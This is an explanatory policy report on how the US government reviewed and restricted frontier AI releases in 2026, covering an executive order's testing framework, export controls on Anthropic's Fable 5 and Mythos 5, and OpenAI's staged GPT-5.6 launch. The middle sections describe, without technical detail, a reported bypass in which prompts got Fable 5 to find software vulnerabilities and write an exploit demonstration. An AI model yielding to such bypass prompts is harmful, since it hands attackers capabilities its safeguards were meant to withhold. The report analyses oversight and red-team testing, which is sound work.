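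Section 3(a) of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Officials must choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models meet it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

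The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model crosses the threshold. Because the criteria are classified, the public cannot comment on them, as it usually can on a federal standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The threshold measures only cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that had dangerous virology capabilities but was poor at hacking.

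**Section 3(b)** tells officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that takes part would be able to do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
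- work with the government to choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order has no criteria for choosing partners. Another section requires CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, which gives some idea of who might benefit.

The 30 days end when the model is released to partners, not when it is released to the public. News reports have often blurred this distinction. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), for example, described the window as ending at public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) follows the order's wording. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden read the order the same way in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model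 Security*. They expect a narrower release to partners after the government's access, and a broad release only later. A company that counts 30 days back from its public launch would therefore start too late, leaving no time for the partner stage. The order doesn't limit how long that stage may last.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore can't cite the benchmark or the 30-day window as legal authority to block a launch. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system in this order anyway, because he would have needed an existing law or a new one from Congress.

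But 3(c) limits only how officials may read section 3. It doesn't prohibit them from restricting a model under another law, and section 5 of the order expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer could complain or withdraw its cooperation, but it couldn't sue under the order.

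The disclaimer also leaves the testing process in place for a future government to use. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a mandatory system would need a government benchmark that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that section 3 creates one. The hardest technical part of a licensing system might already exist if Congress ever wanted to require licenses.

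### What is known of the August framework

An unnamed White House official said on Monday 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Company staff went over it with officials the next day. Forlini's sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended.

Accounts differ on how much the companies already knew. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three and Meta had not seen details of the framework by the morning of the meeting. Both reports could be true if officials changed the draft or had shown the companies only part of it. Forlini also called the document under review on 4 August a draft and was unsure whether it was final, although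 the White House official had called it complete.

The evidence for the framework's reported contents is weaker than the evidence for the dates. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), published on 5 August, reports that three unnamed people told POLITICO the framework exempts open-weight models and concentrates on the best closed models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. No official has confirmed this on the record, but it fits the order's design, since a 30-day preview is of little use for a model that a Chinese company has already put on the internet.

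The framework also seems to apply to models near release, because the order ties the government's access to the date a developer plans to give partners the model. A developer may ask about a model earlier in development, but the order sets no access window for a model used only internally. OpenAI's policy applies earlier, and required safeguards for Astra while OpenAI's own staff were still the only users. A check shortly before release would come too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a company's own testing.

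The strongest evidence that the programme is running comes from the NSA. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the agency had a key role in the programme and that its deputy director said in late August that it wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part. Astra seems an obvious candidate for coverage, given OpenAI's own rating, but it isn't publicly known whether the NSA director designated it or whether OpenAI used the framework.

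Officials have not published the framework's text. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cites three unnamed sources who said at the time of the August meeting that the White House had no plans to publish it. The order makes the benchmark classified, but it neither classifies the framework nor requires officials to publish it. The text was still unavailable on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know. The list included which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer that wants UK AISI to test the same model needs to know whether such sharing is allowed. In November the White House was still withholding key documents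 on the framework.

### A calendar for an imaginary model

Suppose the developer of a model called Larch decides to follow the order. The dates below are invented, but the steps come from section 3.

| Date in 2027 | Step | Can the developer know the date in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer asks whether Larch is a covered frontier model. | Yes. It chooses when to ask. |
| 15 March | The NSA director decides that Larch is covered. | **No.** The order sets no deadline for an answer, and the threshold is classified. |
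| 16 March | Government testers get access. | **No.** The date depends on the NSA's answer and on agreed terms for protecting the model. |
| 15 April | The 30 days of access end. | **No.** The developer knows the maximum length, but not the starting date. |
| 22 April | Trusted partners get Larch. | **No.** The government and the developer must first choose them, and the order has no deadline for that. |
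| 20 May | The developer releases Larch to the public. | **No.** The order sets no length for the partner stage. |
| After 20 May | Officials ask for a change or restrict access. | **No.** They might never do so, or might do so within days. |

Larch takes 80 days to go from the first question to public release, and the order limits only 30 of them. If the NSA's answer, the choice of partners and the partner stage each took two weeks longer, the launch would slip from 20 May to 1 July, even though officials had kept to the 30-day limit.

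The developer could save time by choosing partners while government testers still had the model. It could also ask about Larch earlier, but the answer might then be about a version it was still training. A model below the threshold in January could cross it by March, and the order doesn't specify when a developer should ask again.

The unpublished framework may fix some of these dates, in which case the companies that have seen it can plan better than the table suggests, but their customers can't. A hospital waiting for Larch couldn't tell whether a delay came from the NSA, the partner negotiations or the developer's own engineers. Levi and colleagues advised companies to allow for the access window in their release plans and warned customers to prepare for delays.

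There is little real-world evidence about the partner stage. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in a limited preview, from 26 June to 9 July 2026, but that was before the framework existed, and one case can't show whether two weeks is normal.

A developer could also decline to take part and release Larch on 1 March. The order contains no penalty for that, but the developer would still have to consider what officials could do by other means.

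### Levers outside the framework

Export controls are the strongest of these because they are legally binding. They let the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' access to American technology. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the department applied them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice the public lost access as well.

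The government can influence developers as a customer. In May, unnamed sources described a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Such a rule would not stop a public launch, but a company could lose a large market. Levi and colleagues thought that developers who stayed out of the voluntary framework might also find it harder to win government contracts. The Pentagon has already used its buying power against Anthropic: it has been fighting in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner.

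Officials can also simply ask a company to limit access to a model. In spring 2026, Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview with 50 organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software, and planned to add another 70. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House opposed the expansion, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

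GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a government request changing a release. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI publicly objected, saying such a process should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI said the government affected this release, whereas the public can only guess whether it affected Astra's. But neither OpenAI nor the government published a test result that explained the change.

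Requests have no legal force, so their power depends on what companies expect to happen if they refuse. OpenAI accepted this request two weeks after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. Conner argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every later model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly concluded, on the day of the limited launch, that the order had created an involuntary approval system in practice. The timing supports this view, though OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with an important customer, or have shared some of the government's concern. A request is difficult to challenge once a company accepts it, whatever the company's motive. *Just Security* predicts that courts will block a permit system with no basis in law, but in this case there was no permit for a court to examine.

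Since September the White House has also sought public pledges. Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, its terms include internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that in December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027. The accord sets no common testing method, and the auditors will report to the company's own board, so a bad result would go first to the people already responsible for the release.

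## What the US government did to model releases in 2026

The US government had intervened directly in the companies' releases months before they signed the accord. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market until 1 July. Two weeks after the order, officials persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September the White House reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from British testers.

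Only the Anthropic case involved a legal order. It is also the best documented, because reporters obtained copies of the Commerce Department's letters. The letters are good evidence of what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered. Accounts of why he ordered it come mostly from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to the company, who often contradict each other.

### The release of Fable 5

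Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public and blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had also told officials about the launch date several times, and that they did not object.

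In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic made the stronger claim that the government had approved the deployment. Since Anthropic needed no formal approval, "approved" may only mean that officials knew the date and raised no objection.

There is only weak evidence that officials asked Anthropic to delay Fable 5 before its launch. On the evening of the order, an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, which could mean that Anthropic launched the model against the government's wishes. But later, fuller accounts describe officials trying to get the model withdrawn on 12 June, three days after launch, and the first official was probably talking about the same effort.

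Officials do seem to have set expectations. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) cites multiple sources who said the government had told Anthropic the launch would be the first test case for Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. It is unclear what honouring it would have involved, since agencies had not yet designed its voluntary process.

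### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to damage the launch. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

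A person familiar with Amazon's discussions said that government officials had asked the company for feedback, but Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had run its tests at their request. If it had, the officials were in effect running an informal review after launch; otherwise, they were acting on a tip.

Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met on Friday to decide what to do. A White House official said in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) that they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". They urged Anthropic to withdraw the model and work with the government on the flaw.

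A senior White House official said the administration begged Anthropic for hours in those conversations and used export controls as a last resort. A person close to Anthropic said the administration did not beg, but demanded that the company take the models down within 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat.

Another Anthropic source said the call with that demand took place at 1 p.m. Lutnick's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline would have passed. Both accounts may therefore be partly right, since officials could have started with an ultimatum and kept talking after Anthropic missed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took part in three calls. He argued that the bypass was specific and less dangerous than a broad jailbreak, asked for more time and information, and did not commit to withdrawing the model. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

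### What Lutnick ordered

Lutnick told Anthropic to get an individual licence from his department before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It would last "until further notice", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

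Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Officials had spent the afternoon trying to get Fable 5 withdrawn completely, and the order had that effect, though Lutnick may not have intended to cut off Americans.

He used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that such a letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The procedure is therefore fast but has fewer checks than an ordinary licensing decision.

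Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the interim-control power before.

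Both grounds are open to challenge because using Fable 5 may not involve an export. A user abroad sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, but never receives the model. Mayer Brown points out that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress is also considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

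The military-intelligence regulation applies to a defined set of countries, but Lutnick's order covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible defence that selling a model's answers could gradually give away the technology, because someone could train a rival model on a huge number of them (distillation). The essay finds this argument weak because BIS has previously said that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

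Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so an injunction would have had little left to block.

### The reasons officials gave

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. He described no incident and did not mention Amazon's findings, and Anthropic complained that it had received no specifics. Officials and people familiar with their thinking gave reporters several other reasons:

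- **The bypass.** Administration officials claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable 5's users the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5.
- **The model's capability.** An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first strengthen its own defences. Other models did not pass that bar, the official said.
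- **Anthropic's attitude.** A senior official accused the company of "recklessness", and a person familiar with the government's thinking said that a serious response would have prevented the order.
- **Chinese access.** Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person who said that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos.

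According to the White House, officials threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the order because it had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic described the organisation as a global telecom company and said that Anthropic had cut off its access without being threatened. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House did not mention Chinese access during the talks about Fable 5.

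Each reason implied a different condition for lifting the controls. On 12 June an official said the model had to stay locked until national-security systems were ready, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic couldn't strengthen the government's networks itself. The next day David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the administration hoped to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, which it was able to do. Another source thought an "attitude fix" might be enough. Anthropic had to negotiate without knowing which condition it needed to meet.

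Anthropic already had a bad relationship with the administration. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology after the company refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. One court permanently blocked a key Pentagon supply-chain designation and an appeals court upheld another, Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (2026).

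Sacks and a White House official denied that this dispute had anything to do with the export controls. The timing partly supports them, since officials acted within a day of Amazon's call. But their complaints were largely about trust, which months of litigation had probably affected.

Kessler gave the most formal explanation, telling the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. It is still unclear whether CAISI examined the bypass in the day or so it had before Lutnick signed the letter.

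### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic maintained that the bypass was trivial and essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also said every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. It therefore classed the bypass as a minor jailbreak, one that unlocked only work its filters blocked as a precaution.

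Anthropic ran the comparisons itself and had strong incentives to reach that conclusion. It had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public and was defending a launch that the government had just called a security risk.

It did have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She thought the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. But Anthropic had chosen to show Moussouris the report, and it isn't clear how many signatories had read it.

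The strongest point in Anthropic's favour is that anyone with access to the report could check its comparison. If cheaper models that remained on sale could produce the same results, then removing Fable 5 did little to keep those results from attackers. Officials have not publicly answered this point, and the public has seen no evidence for their much larger claim that the workaround gave users Mythos 5's full abilities.

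The government could still have had good reason to worry. Amazon's demonstration showed only the minimum that the technique could do, and a more skilled attacker might have used it to get something that weaker models could not provide. Several people said that Amazon was not the only company to raise concerns, while Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Officials may have had evidence that Anthropic never saw. However, the evidence now public better supports Anthropic's account.

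### How the controls ended

Talks began as soon as Anthropic shut the models down. Its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and a senior White House official expected a resolution to take more than a few days, according to Politico's *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. According to Anthropic, these are US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick credited the company with "significant progress" but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

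The version with fewer safeguards became available again first. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model, since the government could approve a short list of infrastructure operators but not the whole public.

Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says it stops that technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were, in Anthropic's words, "extraordinarily strong". The law firm Spencer Fane later presented this judgement as the result of CAISI's independent testing, but appears to have relied on Anthropic's announcement.

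If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued his order. That makes it less likely that the problem was a general weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. The order could still have been justified, because strong safeguards can have one serious flaw.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. He cited a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, and Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes Anthropic's commitments as his basis for lifting them. There were three:

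- to look for security risks proactively and address them;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
- to tell the government about malicious activity involving the models.

Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed. It is not obvious when Anthropic would have fulfilled any of the three. The commitment on future models also extends well beyond the original dispute, which concerned two models and one reported bypass.

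Anthropic made more specific promises in its own announcement. Besides the early access for government testers, it would share its threat reports with the government before publication, set aside computing power for government testing, and work with other developers on a voluntary security standard. It also started drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In September, Lutnick said that the administration now trusted Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he told Axios in an interview (*Lutnick*, 2026).

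### What users lost

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, and customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services got it back soon afterwards. Anthropic said the model had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use Anthropic's other models, and Fable 5 had been available for only three days when it was withdrawn, so few businesses could have depended on it. The same order would have done much more damage if the model had been on sale for a year.

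The order was meant to keep a hacking tool from adversaries, but it directly targeted foreign users. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that these included foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries. Many of the defenders also waited longer to regain access, because the partial return on 26 June covered only approved organisations. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to its other American and international partners.

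Fable 5 was more restrictive when it returned. Anthropic admitted that its new classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and the company redirected blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, some users complained about restrictions on coding tasks and basic biology questions. Others objected to new usage limits, but those may have been a commercial decision rather than a consequence of the order.

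Five Democratic senators warned in a letter of 4 August that customers might stop building American models into critical work if the government could withdraw them without notice. Senator Mark Warner's office published the letter with the announcement *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*. The senators noted that the share price of one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the suspension. The rise is poor evidence of what customers did, since investors may have had other reasons to buy. But the senators' warning is plausible, because a company choosing a model for several years would have to consider a risk that it could ignore before June.

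### The staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol

Before the limited launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, OpenAI showed officials its plans and what the models could do. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part.

The press described a stricter arrangement. Stan (2026) wrote in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that officials would approve access customer by customer. TechSpot (2026) cited a report by The Information that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told his staff the same thing.

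If OpenAI only told officials who its partners were, it still chose them, but if officials could reject a name, they were running a small licensing system without the usual legal procedures. Altman's reported remarks to his staff are second-hand, but they are probably a better guide than a carefully worded public announcement. It is unclear how officials decided which customers were acceptable.

According to the same report, the request followed concerns at the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science and technology office. Officials thought a staged release would let US intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model.

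In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI rated it below Critical. But Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a benchmark for exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as many output tokens.

Two weeks earlier, an official had said that models at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Sol may have been close enough to qualify, but this is a guess because officials have not published a definition of that level, and OpenAI compared Sol with April's Mythos model, not Mythos 5.

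OpenAI accepted the limited preview as the best route to a wider release within weeks, and released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. The delay disrupted users less than the Fable 5 suspension because nobody lost a model they were already using. OpenAI and the government have not explained what changed during the 13-day delay to make a wider release acceptable.

Kessler's testimony in July helps explain why a company might agree to such a request. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the executive order's process. His answer comes close to confirming that officials expected the action against Anthropic to influence other developers.

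### The request to put American testing first

On 25 September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report that the White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared new models with partners abroad. UK AISI would therefore get a model only after US agencies had seen it. An official had given a similar reason for locking down Mythos in June.

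The request concerned access for testers rather than customers, but it could still affect a release. If the Americans finished testing shortly before launch, the developer would have to delay the launch or go ahead without British results. If it went ahead, the public might see no government results, because CAISI's assessments are kept private.

The request may also explain why Anthropic reportedly kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release, but this is speculation.

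### The interventions compared

The table also includes the White House's opposition last spring to Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to 70 more organisations. "Unknown" means that the answer cannot be determined from public accounts of the case.

| | Mythos Preview, spring | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, June–July | British testing, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic's plan to add 70 organisations | Amazon's report of a bypass; possibly suspected Chinese access | Concerns at two White House offices | A wish to secure US systems first |
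| Legal basis | Unknown | A 2018 export-control law and a rule on military-intelligence users | None; a request | None; a request |
| Notice given | Before the expansion | 90 minutes, according to Anthropic's side | Before launch; length unknown | Unknown |
| Standard stated | National security and enough computing power; no threshold | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence; no technical threshold | None in public | Secure US systems; no measure of "secure" |
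| Demand | Do not expand access | A licence for every foreign user | Start with a small group of partners known to the government | Hold new models back from UK AISI |
| Duration | Unknown | 18 days; 14 for approved users of Mythos 5 | 13 days | Unknown |
| Condition for ending | Unknown | A new risk evaluation and three commitments, with Lutnick as judge | None in public | Secure US systems |

The four cases are not independent. Anthropic was involved in three of them, and OpenAI accepted the request over GPT-5.6 while the order against Fable 5 was still in force. There may also be other cases, since an official can make a request by telephone and a company that accepts may never mention it.

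On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. This was Anthropic's own decision, not a government intervention, though Amodei argued in the essay that the government should have the power to order such a halt.

There was also speculation that AI models had made mathematical discoveries that could weaken some kinds of encryption. On 3 December the White House said the government had assessed recent cryptography discoveries by AI companies and found no "immediate and widespread threat", CNA reported. The government had not publicly announced the conclusions of its assessments of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

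## The case for voluntary review under confidential rules

The officials who designed the US framework believe a voluntary, mostly private arrangement is the best way to review models that improve every few months. They have made their case in the executive order, a fact sheet and speeches by Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office led the talks with developers.

Cairncross wants to avoid repeating a mistake made with the early internet. According to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026), he said in February that engineers had designed the internet for commerce and communication, without building in security, and had been "reverse engineering" it ever since. In September, according to CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*, he said that governments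 were "buying time for our systems to become more secure". On this view, dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, and review is meant to give defenders a head start. To provide that head start, officials need to see a model early and have its developer's willing help.

Their argument for getting both through a voluntary scheme has four premises:

- Capabilities change faster than officials can write rules.
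- Developers hand over their most sensitive models because they choose to, and because the government protects what it receives.
- Findings that bear on national security need discretion.
- A voluntary scheme can start at once, and officials can correct it as they learn.

### Speed as a reason to avoid rules

Cairncross made the first point most forcefully on 4 August at the Black Hat cybersecurity conference, the same day officials briefed companies on the framework. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported his view that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials had finished making it. He wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which the government and companies exchange information and respond quickly to problems.

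Forty-eight hours is an exaggeration, but the test results partly support him. If a regulator had set the danger threshold at UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks in early 2025, when no model could complete them, it would have needed a new threshold within a year.

This is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of rules that take a year to change, but a much weaker reason to avoid rules about procedure. A requirement that officials answer a developer within ten days, for example, would not go out of date as models got better at hacking. Trump's own order sets a 30-day limit on government access, which he apparently did not expect to become obsolete soon.

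The Biden White House also made the argument from speed in 2023, when it obtained voluntary pledges from many of the same companies, according to Sanger (2026) in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*. Biden later ordered companies to share safety test results with the government, including whether users could trick a model past its safeguards, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Trump scrapped that requirement. It would still have been useful in 2026, because the Fable 5 dispute was about such a bypass.

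### Why developers hand over their models

A model without refusals is one of the most dangerous things a developer owns, because a thief could misuse it without a jailbreak. The order published in the Federal Register therefore subjects government access to requirements on cybersecurity, insider risk and nondisclosure. Developers had already frequently given CAISI such models under voluntary agreements, which NIST said it had drafted to be flexible enough to allow a rapid response to advances in AI.

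Willing developers also provide help that would be hard to specify in a law. A source told Axios that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions while CAISI tested GPT-5.6. A company that was only obeying a legal demand might deliver the model and little else. Companies benefit too. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that CAISI's technical and national-security expertise complements the company's own testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

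However, an agency can keep a promise of confidentiality only if its systems are secure. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

The best evidence for voluntary access is that all the leading American developers take part. In May, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* listed Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as participants. They might take part because they find the testing useful, or because they are afraid to refuse.

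The dates help somewhat in telling which. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, long before the US government had restricted access to any of their models. The other three signed in May 2026, one day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory review. Their negotiations must have taken longer than a day, so the reports can't have prompted them, but the companies may already have known that officials were discussing mandatory review.

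The British experience is a better test of voluntary review, because UK AISI cannot punish a developer for refusing. American developers have still given it unreleased models since 2024, so voluntary access can work without the threat of punishment. But some developers will eventually refuse, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1 before its release, perhaps because the White House had asked that American testing come first.

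No comparable refusal is known in the United States. Every developer may be satisfied, or refusing may have become too damaging. A refusal could also have stayed secret because, as CBS News noted, neither the companies nor the government has to disclose who took part. The five companies' participation therefore doesn't show whether they feel free to leave.

Officials can also hardly expect developers to volunteer for review under confidential rules they haven't read. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that companies left out of the August briefing might not submit their models because they knew too little about the framework.

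### Discretion and the unpublished framework

Suppose government testers find that a new model can break into a control system used by hundreds of water utilities. Announcing this immediately would tell attackers where to look before the utilities could fix the flaw. The testers need to be able to warn the developer and the utilities first, and to keep the finding confidential while the developer and the utilities work on it.

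That is a strong argument for keeping findings confidential, at least for a time. Defenders of secrecy also claim that publishing the tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass them. Neither point obviously applies to the unclassified framework, which covers matters such as how developers approach the government and how the two choose trusted partners.

Officials have said very little about why they kept the framework private. A White House official told Axios that the framework being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone, but that statement gives no reason for withholding the text. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. Forlini could not establish whether officials were protecting national security, avoiding comments from outside experts, or acting from some other motive. According to Semafor's sources,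 officials told companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework.

A defender could give better reasons. The framework is supposed to describe how the government protects models in its possession, and a thief might find that useful. Officials may also find it easier to revise a document that few people have read, and companies may comment more frankly in private. These reasons could justify removing some passages or delaying publication for a few months, but they don't explain why officials were still withholding key documents in November.

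Officials consulted outsiders, but the ones known by name were developers. On 19 May Cairncross met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Reflection AI about the planned order (Srivastava, 2026, *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*). Data Privacy + Security Insider reported that his office later sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. The White House official told Axios that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies than those three.

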